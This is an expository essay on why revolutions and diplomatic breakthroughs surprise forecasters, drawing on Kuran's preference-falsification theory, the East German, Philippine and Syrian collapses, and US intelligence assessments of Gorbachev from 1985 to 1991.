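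In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and argued that they made public what people had privately known about how bad the regime was. She calls this an informational cascade, in which people learn from others' actions and add to the evidence by acting themselves. In her theory, the size of a crowd matters less than how far it exceeds expectations, and ordinary people with moderate views are more convincing than known radicals. This improves on the simplest version of Kuran's model, in which the people who hate the regime most always protest first. In Egypt in 2011, moderates began the protests, while the Muslim Brotherhood, which had more to fear from the police, held back. Lohmann's account also explains why the Monday marches later dwindled, since people learned little from another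 march once everyone knew what the earlier ones had revealed.

Few East Germans had expected the revolution of 1989. At Kuran's request, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans in February and March 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes. Another 18 per cent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 per cent said that it had taken them completely by surprise. Even these figures probably overstate the respondents' foresight, given how readily Fischhoff and Beyth's students remembered having expected what later happened. Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and dissident, told the US Congress that when the police arrested him on 27 October 1989, he did not know whether he would be in prison for two days or two years. Parliament elected him president of Czechoslovakia on 29 December.

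However, a youth research institute in Leipzig had been running anonymous polls for years, and the share of apprentices who identified strongly with the East German state fell from about half in 1985 to under a fifth in October 1988. Lohmann thinks the public was largely unaware of these results. *Now out of Never* notes that Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on opinion polls carried a reminder to researchers not to share its contents even with friends. A foreign analyst who had obtained the apprentices' answers would have known that the regime was quickly losing the support of young people, but not whether anyone was willing to join the first person to protest.

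### The decision not to shoot

Thresholds depend on what people expect the police to do, so the rulers' choices matter too. On 9 October about 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting in Leipzig, according to a city press release quoted by Europe for Visitors. Police had beaten demonstrators in several cities that weekend, and the East German leadership had publicly defended China's June massacre of protesters. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. The acting party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions and let the crowd pass. He got no answer until it had marched round the ring road.

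*Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) stresses that no group organised that gathering. That made it hard to stop by arresting leaders, but it does not explain why nobody gave the order to fire. Part of the explanation is that the leadership was dividing, and nine days later Erich Honecker's colleagues forced him out. *German Reunification* observes that the rulers were also losing the 2.3 million members of their party. Gorbachev, meanwhile, kept the Soviet garrison in its barracks. China's leaders faced crowds at least as large that year, but they sent in the army and stayed in power. Dimitrov's *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* counts ten Communist regimes that fell between 1989 and 1991 and five that did not.

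In the Philippines in 1986, a split at the top came first. President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election held on 7 February. Officers close to his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, had been planning a coup, and Marcos had found out. On 22 February Enrile and the deputy chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, broke with Marcos and shut themselves in a military camp in Manila with a few hundred men. Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, called on Catholics over the radio to protect the rebels. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the avenue outside, the marines sent against the camp refused to drive their armoured vehicles through the crowd, and a helicopter unit changed sides. Marcos flew into exile on 25 February.

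Kuran's model can account for this because it gives some people more weight than others, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. In Petrograd in 1917, the regiments that normally guarded the tsar were away at the front, and the recruits who had replaced them fell apart when they faced the crowds. The dynasty fell within four days. Khomeini understood how much soldiers mattered and told his followers to attack the army "in its heart". Soldiers also have thresholds for joining the opposition, and an officer who orders a unit to fire may find that they are low enough for the unit to refuse.

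### Syria in 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell to an armed offensive. Kuran deliberately left prolonged civil wars out of his theory, though he thought it could be extended to them. The Syrian army's collapse still looked much like Petrograd's, and it contradicted what experts and ministers had said publicly. In 2017 Robert Ford, a former American ambassador to Syria, told The National that Assad had won and would stay in power. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023. In July 2024 the foreign ministers of eight EU countries asked the EU to rethink its Syria policy. One of them, Austria's Alexander Schallenberg, argued that Assad was still firmly in control while the opposition was fragmented or in exile.

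Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked on 27 November 2024 and took most of Aleppo within three days. On 4 December Assad raised the pay of career soldiers by half. By 8 December he had fled to Moscow. The weaknesses behind the collapse were public knowledge. The economy was in ruins, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had just badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Schallenberg's view was a fair description of Syria in July, but he took the fact that the army had not deserted as proof that it would fight.

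Many Syrians are freer than they were under Assad, but the outcome is uncertain and not yet positive. In March 2025 some 1,400 people, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority, were killed on the coast in violence involving forces aligned with the new government. In July hundreds more died in fighting in the mainly Druze province of Sweida. In October small electoral committees chose members of a new assembly, and by the end of 2025 Syrians had still not voted in a general election.

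Kuran offers one reason sudden falls so often end badly. New rulers have just watched a regime's apparent support vanish in weeks, and they know that some of their own supporters joined late and insincerely. Fear of a second cascade gives them a motive to repress even people who marched with them. Iran's new government executed or imprisoned thousands who had demonstrated against the Shah and closed the universities for two years. The Philippines did better, although Corazon Aquino, who succeeded Marcos, survived several coup attempts. East Germany did best, probably because its people quickly joined a working democracy next door.

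### Are revolutions unpredictable in principle?

Kuran (1995) argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions will go on surprising the world as long as people hide their preferences. He accepted that a theory that accurately forecast revolutions, including their dates, would refute him, but nobody has built one.

The claim rests on several obstacles, some stronger than others. Hidden opinion is the weakest, since the Leipzig institute measured it with anonymous questionnaires. Thresholds are much harder to measure, because few people know what they would do if a fifth of their town were in the street, and no poll is precise enough to detect the change of mind by one person that separates society A from society B.

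A numerical example by Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, suggests a deeper difficulty. She built it for another purpose, to dispute Opp's view that the Leipzig protesters marched because they overrated their own influence. Three protesters out of ten are enough to bring down the regime, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. Each person knows only their own cost of protesting, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and joins if that cost is lower than the chance of being the one who tips the balance. Three patterns of behaviour then confirm themselves:

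- Everyone expects the others to stay at home, and nobody protests.
- Each person has a 3.6 per cent chance of protesting, which gives the revolt a chance of about half a per cent.
- Each person has a 28 per cent chance of protesting, which gives the revolt a chance of about 57 per cent.

The people, costs and rewards are identical in all three patterns. An analyst who knew every number in the model would still not know which pattern the ten people would settle into, because that depends on what they expect of one another. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) presents a model with a similar feature. In one of its equilibria, structural conditions influence how many people mobilise, while in the other there is certain to be no revolution.

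Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Kuran noted that announcing that a country was ripe for revolution might start one or frighten the government into preventing it.

One weakness of the theory is that it is easier to apply after an event than before. If a regime falls, we can infer that its people had thresholds like society B's, and if it survives, that they had thresholds like society A's. Kuran also chose his three main cases because they had been surprises, so they cannot show how often revolutions surprise people. The better evidence for the theory is that its mechanism works when fully specified. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used a computer simulation of Kuran's model to explain both why cascades are possible and why they are rare.

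### Fragility and timing

Other researchers do forecast instability, using data that anyone can collect. A team led by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, working with a CIA-funded task force, published the best-known model in 2010. It used a country's regime type, its infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities. It distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable with more than 80 per cent accuracy, two years in advance. Partial democracies divided into hostile factions were at the greatest risk.

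That result is weaker evidence against Kuran than it seems. Suppose that 3 countries out of 150 become unstable in a given year, and that a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those countries and 80 per cent of the rest. It will flag two or three of the countries that become unstable, along with about 29 that do not. A flagged country therefore has roughly a 1 in 13 chance of instability that year, against about 1 in 200 for the others. This is very useful to an aid agency deciding where to keep emergency stocks, but too imprecise for an ambassador deciding whether to leave. *Business Cycles with Revolutions* similarly finds that revolutions and coups are more common in downturns and in regimes between democracy and autocracy, but that such data explain very little of when they happen.

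Goldstone's team also left peaceful moves towards democracy out of its forecasts, which covered civil wars, genocides and "adverse" changes of regime. Researchers could in principle forecast such moves, but the model's accuracy on the events it covered is little evidence that it could have picked out East Germany.

A government can be fragile for a long time. If its hazard rate, the chance that it falls in a given year after surviving until then, is 8 per cent, it has a 57 per cent chance of falling within ten years. Yet the sensible forecast for any single year is that it will survive, so an analyst can be right both to call it fragile and to expect it to last the year. In the 1980s the sociologist Randall Collins argued that the Soviet Union's military burdens and exposed position would break up its empire over the coming decades. He was right about the break-up, but it came much sooner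 than he expected.

Kuran defined fragility more exactly, as the size of the change a successful revolution would bring minus the size of the push needed to start it. If open opposition would have to jump from zero to 50 per cent before it could grow by itself, and would then settle at 80 per cent, fragility is 0.3. If a jump to 20 per cent would be enough to bring everyone over, it is 0.8. In both cases the government has unanimous public support the day before the push. The measure does not predict when the push will come.

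Forecasting gets easier once the push has come. Before 9 October 1989 an observer of East Germany had to guess whether the police would fire on a large crowd. That evening they did not fire on a crowd of 70,000, and the observer could have learned this when the crowd did. The crowd grew by more than half the following Monday, and Honecker fell two days after that. The timing of the Wall's opening on 9 November was still accidental, but an analyst who raised the odds of great change in East Germany on the morning of 10 October would have done so a month before the Wall opened.

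## How US intelligence judged Gorbachev

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, American analysts had to decide whether he would change his country's policy towards the West. Their views are unusually easy to check because they wrote them down as events unfolded and the CIA has since released many of the papers. The CIA's *At Cold War's End*, which the agency historian Benjamin Fischer edited in 1999, reprints 24 of them. Most are National Intelligence Estimates, on which all the agencies had to agree. The CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis also issued its own papers. Douglas MacEachin, who ran that office from 1984 until March 1989, prints excerpts from 36 documents in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* to answer the charge that the agency had missed the Soviet decline. He was defending his own work, and the CIA chose which secret papers to release, but about a third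 of his documents had never been secret.

### The dissent of 1986

US intelligence agencies first disagreed over how the Soviet economy would affect Gorbachev's policies. The economy had been slowing for a decade, Gorbachev wanted to rebuild its factories, and CIA analysts thought he would eventually have to take resources from the armed forces to do it. In a November 1985 estimate, the CIA judged that his troubles at home would probably affect his foreign and defence policies. The heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Air Force intelligence dissented.

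In April 1986 the CIA's Soviet office was in the minority as the agencies prepared to issue an estimate of how many new long-range nuclear weapons Moscow would deploy over the next decade. The estimate had a low and a high projection, and MacEachin's office worked out what each would cost. Even the low one required Soviet spending on these weapons to grow by 11 per cent a year, or more than two-thirds in five years, and the high one required 13 per cent a year. Spending had grown nearly that fast only once, at 10 per cent a year from 1966 to 1970. It had started from a much lower base then, and the economy was growing by about 5 per cent a year, more than twice the rate the analysts expected for the late 1980s. If the projections were right, Gorbachev could not be serious about the industrial programme at the centre of his agenda.

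The office set out this argument on 22 April in a memorandum to the CIA's deputy director for intelligence and asked to record a dissent, but the estimate came out without one. MacEachin recalls that some officials thought Gorbachev's programme was only a gambit to gain "breathing space".

The dissenters did not foresee what Gorbachev would do either. They noted that he could pay for the missiles by cutting his conventional forces, but thought this would run against the trend in Soviet strategy. He cut the conventional forces first. Production figures would not have helped them. According to Defense Intelligence Agency data in the House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989), Soviet factories built 3,000 tanks in 1985 and 3,500 in 1988, and their output of other armoured fighting vehicles rose from 4,200 to 5,250. Until Gorbachev announced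 the cut, an analyst who relied only on what could be counted had good reason to expect none.

### A possible "breakout"

In July 1987 the Soviet office predicted that Gorbachev would seek arms control agreements before President Reagan left office. He signed the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles that December. The next question was whether he would cut Soviet forces without waiting for a treaty.

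On 11 May 1988 Major General Larry Budge, the National Intelligence Council's officer for conventional forces, proposed an estimate on a Soviet arms control "breakout". His memorandum is in the CIA's *Possible SNIE on Soviet Unilateral Force Cuts* (1988). He thought several circumstances, most of which a careful reader could have learned from newspapers, might now make unilateral cuts attractive to Moscow. The Soviet army had a huge stock of obsolescent weapons that took many men to operate. The economy was not responding to reform. Industry would need skilled technicians just as the supply of young men was shrinking, and the Western public expected more cuts after the INF Treaty.

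Budge, however, treated the possible cut as a danger. He worried that an incoming American administration would respond hastily and worsen the military balance, or fail to respond and look bad. Arms control specialists normally use "breakout" for a state's sudden escape from treaty limits, so Budge was using a word for a threat to describe a reduction in Soviet forces.

A colleague replied the next day that the estimate was needed, but guessed that Gorbachev lacked "the political clout necessary for such a move". The military opposed unilateral cuts, and the question had become a test of strength inside the leadership. The colleague also wanted the agencies to say how much notice Washington could expect, and thought it might be a fair amount because so much talk was coming out of Moscow under glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness.

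The Soviet office went further in a June 1988 study. It described a dispute between civilian specialists, who argued that the Soviet Union did not need to match every Western weapon, and officers, who accepted flat budgets but rejected unilateral cuts. Unless the leadership changed or a crisis broke out abroad, the analysts saw "a good chance" that Gorbachev would "turn to unilateral defense cuts" by the end of the decade.

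MacEachin later summarised this as a forecast of a "significant" or "sizable" cut, but the passage he prints is more cautious. It gives no size for the cut, and a few sentences earlier the analysts expected "continued high but flat or slowly growing defense spending". A reader could have found support there for expecting a cut or for expecting none. The passage was still closer to what happened than anything the agencies agreed on that year.

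The doubt about Gorbachev's power became outdated in the autumn. On 27 September the Soviet office warned that his rivals in the Politburo might move against him, or that he might move first. Three days later Gorbachev retired several of them and reorganised the party machine.

Even a spy in the Kremlin that summer would have had trouble predicting Gorbachev's unilateral troop cut. In June Georgy Arbatov, head of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada, sent Gorbachev a memorandum that included a reduction of 500,000 men. But according to the National Security Archive, the Soviet leaders still thought of it as part of a mutual reduction. Anyone who had stolen the memorandum would have known the right number but expected the West to have to make cuts too.

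### The agreed view of November 1988

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Policy During the Next Phase of Arms Control in Europe* (1988) is a special estimate, based on information up to 17 November. Eight organisations took part: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau, and the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Their key judgments included these:

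- Moscow and its allies would rather "negotiate with NATO to achieve mutual reductions" than cut their conventional forces alone.
- An agreement acceptable to Moscow "could take years" and "might not even be possible".
- Outside the negotiations, "the Soviets may also take unilateral initiatives".
- By removing some forces from Eastern Europe, "especially all from Hungary", they could make "significant political gains in Western Europe at tolerable risks".
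- The evidence was "insufficient to predict with confidence when and whether a withdrawal announcement might be made".

The agencies had therefore considered a unilateral withdrawal and understood why it would suit Moscow, but they did not estimate how likely or how large it would be. They warned that the Soviets might pass off a reorganisation of their army as a reduction. Like Budge, they described conciliatory moves as hostile, calling them "gambits" and "ploys". They expected West Germany to be the ally most responsive to them.

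The agencies' firmest judgment proved the least accurate. NATO was proposing equal limits, which would have required the Warsaw Pact to give up about 25,000 tanks and NATO about 900. The agencies wrote that the Pact "will not accept" the proposal. Six months later Moscow accepted the principle of equal limits, and in November 1990 it signed a treaty based on them.

### 7 December 1988

On the morning of Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations, MacEachin was briefing a Senate task force in Washington. Robert Blackwell, the National Intelligence Council's officer for the Soviet Union, was with him. In the transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Task Force* (1988), MacEachin begins by telling Senator Bill Bradley that in about fifteen minutes they might learn whether one of his judgments was correct. Rumours of a Soviet cut had reached the newspapers, and some put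 it at about a million men. MacEachin had long argued that Gorbachev would have to take resources from the military, and he said there had been "lots of evidence" since the summer of a cut in Eastern Europe. Washington did get some notice, as the colleague who answered Budge had expected, but it came as rumours, some of which doubled the size of the cut.

Blackwell stepped out to watch part of the speech on television. Later in the session, MacEachin read out a bulletin saying that Gorbachev would cut his forces by 500,000 over two years. A committee staffer suggested that most of the cuts could easily come from East Asia. "Don't bet on that," said Blackwell. He had already told Bradley that a dramatic move on conventional arms would mean Gorbachev had much more support in the leadership than the analysts had thought.

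Gorbachev was giving up roughly a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, which had about 5.2 million men. He also promised to remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from the forces facing NATO. The cuts included withdrawing 5,300 of the tanks and 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of staff and most senior Soviet officer, left his post the same day. He had repeatedly and publicly opposed unilateral cuts that year, and a foreign analyst who took him at his word would have ruled out such cuts.

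MacEachin told Congress that if his analysts had predicted the offer a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". The CIA collection that quotes this testimony also records his admission that the agency had never really looked at the Soviet Union as a country where pressure for political transformation might be building. He said that if such a study had existed, he would not have published it, because "people would have been calling for my head".

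### Suspicion and revision in 1989

The agencies revised their forecasts quickly once they could study concrete plans. In an estimate issued later in December 1988, they told policymakers that economic weakness gave the West considerable leverage over Moscow, though they had in mind better terms in negotiations, not an end to the Cold War. In February 1989 they announced a "drastic alteration" in their forecast of Soviet ground forces. The forces had grown for 25 years, and the agencies now thought they would probably not grow again before the end of the century. By September the agencies thought they could give four to five weeks' warning of the kind of attack Warsaw Pact planners preferred, significantly more than in 1984.

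The White House was slower to change its view of Gorbachev. Brent Scowcroft, who became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser in January 1989, wrote later that he had been "suspicious of Gorbachev's motives and skeptical of his prospects". He believed that Gorbachev wanted to revive the Soviet Union so that it could compete with the West. He thought this made Gorbachev potentially more dangerous than his predecessors, each of whom had ended the West's wishful thinking by acting aggressively. On this reasoning, almost nothing a Soviet leader did could count as good news, because friendliness was more alarming than hostility.

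Scowcroft also had other reasons for doubt. He had seen the détente of the 1970s fail, and he feared that the United States would disarm while the Soviet military stayed intact. Moscow was still sending large amounts of aid to the government it had installed in Afghanistan. He thought that Gorbachev's United Nations speech contained "little of military significance". American visitors were soon able to test that claim.

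A House Armed Services Committee delegation visited East Germany and the Soviet Union in August 1989. Soviet officials told it that 2,714 of the 5,300 tanks and 24,509 of the 50,000 soldiers due to leave Eastern Europe had already gone. Gorbachev had promised to disband whole divisions, but the army was moving many of their infantry fighting vehicles into the divisions that stayed. It had also given no details of the larger reductions inside the Soviet Union. Several experts on the trip blamed the General Staff, which had opposed the cuts and now seemed to be limiting their effect. Most American military specialists still agreed that a reduction of this size would significantly weaken the Soviet ability to mount a large offensive. Scowcroft had been right to wait for evidence, but by the autumn most of it contradicted his view.

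That October, the National Intelligence Council wrote in a memorandum that the withdrawals were "totally unilateral" and that Moscow was free to change them. It added that Gorbachev had a strong interest in being seen to keep his promises. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media has published the memorandum.

The most useful estimate of the year came out in April, as Bush's officials were finishing a review of Soviet policy. The agencies agreed that the United States could probably reach favourable agreements with Moscow over the next five to seven years. They disagreed about what would follow, and set out both views in the main text under the heading "Disagreements" rather than putting the dissent in a footnote. Some analysts thought the new policies were largely tactical and saw a serious risk that Moscow would return to its old behaviour once the economy recovered. Others thought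 Gorbachev had fundamentally rethought Soviet interests, and pointed to the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Moscow's tolerance of power-sharing in Eastern Europe. Both groups offered evidence a president could look for. The agencies still concluded that the Soviet Union would remain an adversary for the foreseeable future.

US analysts also misjudged Eastern Europe. In May 1988 they listed three extreme possibilities for the region: popular upheaval, sweeping reform and a conservative backlash. Versions of all three occurred. But the analysts also wrote that Gorbachev would intervene as a last resort "to preserve party rule and decisive Soviet influence", and he instead allowed both to end. This surprised Soviet officials too, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, believed that Gorbachev himself never expected the whole region to leave the Soviet orbit within months.

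By the end of 1989, Bush's advisers had accepted that Gorbachev meant what he said. After meeting him at Malta in early December, Bush was confident that Gorbachev was sincerely trying to match his words with actions. The doubts were now about how long Gorbachev would last.

### A united Germany in NATO

US analysts did not forecast in any estimate the greatest Soviet concession of the period, Gorbachev's agreement that a united Germany could join NATO. He had agreed to this within eight months of the opening of the Berlin Wall, although East Germany was Moscow's main prize from the Second World War and the base for its largest army abroad.

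According to the CIA collection, an assessment the agencies issued in February 1990 did not consider unification, although that month the four occupying powers and the two German states agreed on a framework for negotiating it. An April estimate discussed how a united Germany would affect its eastern neighbours, but not whether Moscow would accept it in NATO. At the White House on 31 May, Bush asked Gorbachev whether the Germans had the right to choose their own alliance, and Gorbachev unexpectedly agreed that they did. Scowcroft wrote that he "could scarcely believe" what he was witnessing, and the Soviet delegation was in uproar. In mid-July Gorbachev dropped his remaining conditions in a private talk with Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor.

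No analyst could have predicted the exchange of 31 May. When Valentin Falin, a senior official of the Soviet party's Central Committee, was asked afterwards why Moscow had given up East Germany without a fight, he said Gorbachev "confided in no one". But the agencies could have estimated the odds. A united Germany in NATO had been an American goal since late 1989, the East German economy was collapsing, and Gorbachev needed Western help. The president was pursuing his policy without a formal judgment from his intelligence agencies on how Moscow was likely to respond.

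### Why the agreed forecasts lagged

The Director of Central Intelligence signs an estimate, but the agencies negotiate its wording. They are most likely to accept a sentence that none of them strongly objects to, and a forecast that the status quo will continue usually meets that standard. In June 1988 one CIA office wrote that there was "a good chance" of unilateral cuts. In November eight organisations wrote that the Soviets "may" take unilateral initiatives. The two papers did not cover exactly the same events, but the president would have learned less from the second.

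The agencies sometimes published minority views, including the military dissent of 1985, the two opposing views of April 1989 and a CIA dissent that November. Some dissenters were wrong, as when the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Air Force doubted in 1985 that economic trouble would change Soviet defence policy.

Military planning also favoured the assumption that the Soviet threat would continue. Fischer describes the yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces as the "bible" of American war planners and weapons managers. A missile designed in 1986 might have to serve until 2010, so planners sensibly asked what the enemy could deploy in that time. This becomes a problem when other readers take the answer as a forecast of what the enemy will do. The 1986 projections were plausible as a limit on Soviet capacity, but MacEachin objected that the agencies were presenting them as the likely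 course. A lower projection would have weakened the case for American weapons, and the services that wanted those weapons had their own intelligence staffs taking part in the estimates. This gave the services a motive to resist a lower figure, though it does not prove that anyone acted on it. In March 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency and the CIA told Congress that they had no significant differences over the Soviet economy.

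MacEachin's remark about being called crazy suggests a third reason, the penalties analysts face. Suppose an analyst loses nine points of reputation for predicting a breakthrough that does not happen, but only one for failing to predict one that does. If the chance of a breakthrough is *p*, an analyst who predicts it loses 9 × (1 − *p*) points on average, and one who keeps quiet loses *p*. The analyst therefore loses less by predicting it only when 9 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, which means *p* is above 90 per cent.

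| Chance of a breakthrough | Average cost of predicting it | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 |

If ten possible breakthroughs each have an 80 per cent chance, eight will happen on average. An analyst who predicts all ten loses nine points for each of the two that fail, or 18 in total, while one who says nothing loses one point for each of the eight that happen. Silence is therefore better for the analyst's career, but it leaves the government unprepared for eight breakthroughs. Leaders who hear nothing also cannot tell whether the analyst thinks the chance is 5 per cent or 85 per cent.

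Analysts are usually penalised more for missing an attack than for wrongly predicting one, whereas the reverse is true of peace offers. If the penalty for failing to warn of an attack is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, the analyst should warn whenever the chance of attack is above 10 per cent. If the evidence put the chance of an attack and of a peace offer at 50 per cent each, the same analyst would therefore warn of the attack and say nothing about the offer.

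Nobody has measured the real ratio, and nine is only an illustration. MacEachin's career suggests that the ratio was lower for cautious forecasts. His office predicted unilateral cuts in June 1988, and five years later the CIA put him in charge of all its analysis. But the June forecast gave no number and had a deadline eighteen months away. The forecast he thought people would have called crazy was a cut of 500,000 announced on a particular occasion. If the heaviest penalties fall on precise predictions, analysts will protect themselves with phrases such as "may" and "a good chance". A stated probability of 30 per cent would have been more informative than "may", and it would have exposed analysts to much less ridicule than a flat prediction.

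### The dispute over the CIA's record

After the Soviet Union broke up, critics accused the CIA of missing the decline that led to the breakup. MacEachin names Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan as perhaps the most prominent and influential of them. In an October 1995 editorial, the *New York Times* wrote that the agency had taken the Soviet Union for an economic power "when it was actually an economic wreck".

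The documents do not support this charge. In 1979 CIA director Stansfield Turner publicly told Congress that Soviet growth would inevitably keep declining through most of the 1980s. In 1981 the agency's economists called the Soviet consumer sector "primitive, grossly unbalanced and in massive disequilibrium". A panel of outside economists commissioned by the House intelligence committee in 1991 found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the CIA's annual public reports could think they described a booming economy.

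The critics had a better case about particular numbers. The economist Anders Åslund argued that if the Soviet economy had really grown by nearly 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s, as the CIA estimated, Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense. MacEachin replied that output statistics include tanks and goods that nobody buys, so total output can grow while people's lives get worse. This is a fair answer on growth, but it does not justify the agency's comparisons of the size of different economies. In 1989 the agency wrote that the Soviet economy had once reached almost 60 per cent of the size of the American one, although its calculations in roubles and in dollars differed by more than 25 percentage points. Its *World Factbook* for 1987 showed East Germans producing more per head than West Germans, because two teams had converted the currencies in different ways. Another CIA handbook published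 that year put West German output per head 32 per cent ahead. The outside economists also criticised the way the agency compared Soviet and American output.

The journalists and senators who criticized the CIA's political analysis had a stronger case, and MacEachin's 1988 remarks are some of the best evidence for it. MacEachin answers in his monograph that the agency had long predicted some kind of political confrontation, whose timing and form depended on decisions that even Gorbachev could not have foreseen. *The CIA Vindicated*, by Berkowitz and Richelson, defends the agencies more boldly, pointing out that the November 1985 estimate forecast five years of stability, a period that ended just before the collapse of 1991. But the sentence they quote begins "Over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future", so the forecast extended further. Even within the five years, Lithuania declared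 independence and the Communist Party lost its legal monopoly of power, both in the same week of March 1990.

Their case is stronger for 1989. That September the CIA's Soviet office said Gorbachev's reforms rested on "questionable premises and wishful thinking". In November the other agencies agreed that the turmoil would probably be manageable, but the CIA formally dissented, warning of a significant chance that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events". Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, recalled that these warnings led the White House to set up a secret group under Condoleezza Rice, the president's adviser on Soviet affairs, to plan for a Soviet collapse.

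Fischer and other defenders of the record add that the agencies usually foresaw the right events and only misjudged how soon they would come. This claim can be checked against the dated forecasts.

| Date | Forecast | What happened | Nature of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | The Afghan government will not survive the Soviet withdrawal | It lasted until 1992 | Timing, by about three years |
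| May 1988 | In the last resort Moscow will intervene in Eastern Europe | It did not | Direction |
| June 1988 (CIA only) | Good chance of unilateral defence cuts by the end of the decade | Gorbachev announced them within six months | None, though the forecast gave no size |
| November 1988 | The Warsaw Pact will reject equal ceilings | Moscow accepted them in May 1989 | Direction |
| November 1989 | The turmoil will be manageable | Gorbachev lost control, as the CIA's dissent had warned | Direction |
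| April 1991 (CIA only) | Hardliners are preparing to use force, and a coup may well fail | A coup failed in August | None |
| July 1991 | The Communist Party will probably lose power within five years | Parliament banned it within six weeks or so | Timing |
| September 1991 | A loose association of republics is most likely, and disintegration least likely | By the end of the year there were fifteen independent states, most of them in a weak commonwealth | Size |

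Some of the errors were about timing. One forecast allowed five years for the Communist Party to fall, but the party fell within weeks. The agencies also misjudged whether Moscow would use force and whether it would accept unequal cuts, and in both cases Gorbachev was more conciliatory than they expected. The two CIA papers in the table were more accurate than the joint estimates, but the agency selected them for release, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of its unpublished work.

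Policymakers did not always listen when the analysts were right. The National Security Council asked for the April 1991 paper *The Soviet Cauldron* but, according to an account cited in the CIA collection, dismissed its conclusions as biased towards Boris Yeltsin, who was elected president of Russia seven weeks later.

The agencies' last big forecast was too gloomy. In November 1991 they expected the coming winter to bring "the most significant civil disorder" in the former Soviet Union since the Bolsheviks consolidated power. They considered a possible clash between Russia and Ukraine, both of which had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and worried about food, fuel and the loyalty of the army. There was fighting in the Caucasus, but the famine and general civil war they feared did not happen. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

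## Are good surprises missed more often than bad ones?

The American agencies expected too little of Moscow in 1988 and 1989, then too much chaos in the winter of 1991. Their record covers a single rivalry, which historians have studied closely partly because it ended unexpectedly. To test the claim that analysts miss good surprises more often than bad ones, a researcher would have to list every breakthrough above a certain size, work out what share forecasters had thought unlikely, and do the same for attacks and breakdowns. Nobody seems to have done this. Scored forecasts, statistics on rivalries and the history of surprise attacks each provide part of the answer, and they support the claim much less strongly than the famous cases do.

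### The theorists and the end of the Cold War

In 1992 the historian John Lewis Gaddis accused the field of international relations of failing to foresee the end of the Cold War. Its scholars had spent decades trying to make the subject scientific by counting wars and disputes, studying the balance of power among states, or looking for long-run patterns of change. Gaddis judged these methods by their forecasts and concluded that they worked no better than the older ones they were meant to replace.

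The political scientists James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett replied in 1996 that Gaddis was asking for prophecy. They argued that a scientific prediction is conditional, meaning that if one thing happens, another will follow. For example, democracies very rarely fight one another, so tension should fall if the autocratic side of a rivalry becomes more democratic. Some scholars had noticed this implication before the Cold War ended.

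The reply is partly right. In June 1988 Gorbachev won his party's approval for contested elections, which took place the following March. An analyst who accepted the theory had reason that summer to expect better relations with Moscow. But it was harder to foresee in 1984 that a Soviet leader would hold such elections, and the theory gave nobody a reason to expect it.

One of Gaddis's main targets was J. David Singer, a political scientist who spent much of his career collecting statistics on war. Singer pointed out in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* that the critics had failed to distinguish between the collapse of the Soviet state, the end of the armed rivalry with the United States, and the change in Soviet policy that connected them. Someone could foresee one and miss the others. In 1986, Singer had published a scenario in which an American nuclear strike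 on an East German city went unanswered, the world was appalled, American voters voted out their government, and the rivalry wound down. He set it in 1988 and later noted that he had got the year right, "albeit via a very different sequence of events".

Singer was harder on others, above all the intelligence agencies, whose staff he thought had little training in scientific methods and strong reasons to conform. But he also admitted misjudging a 1985 conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia". He and several colleagues had declined to attend because the Unification Church was behind it and many of the participants were ardent cold warriors. When he read the papers later, he found them serious and thought he owed the organisers an apology. So some people did predict the collapse, but their politics and sponsors made them easy to ignore.

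Cox (2009), in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, looks for the error among Soviet specialists rather than general theorists. The specialists disagreed about how the Soviet system worked, but most saw it as the living alternative to market capitalism and concluded that it would probably last despite its troubles. *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, from International Affairs at LSE, takes Cox to mean that the specialists had poor information, but his account seems closer to saying that they had the wrong theory of the Soviet Union. The distinction matters for forecasting because more spies or better statistics would have fixed poor information but not a wrong theory.

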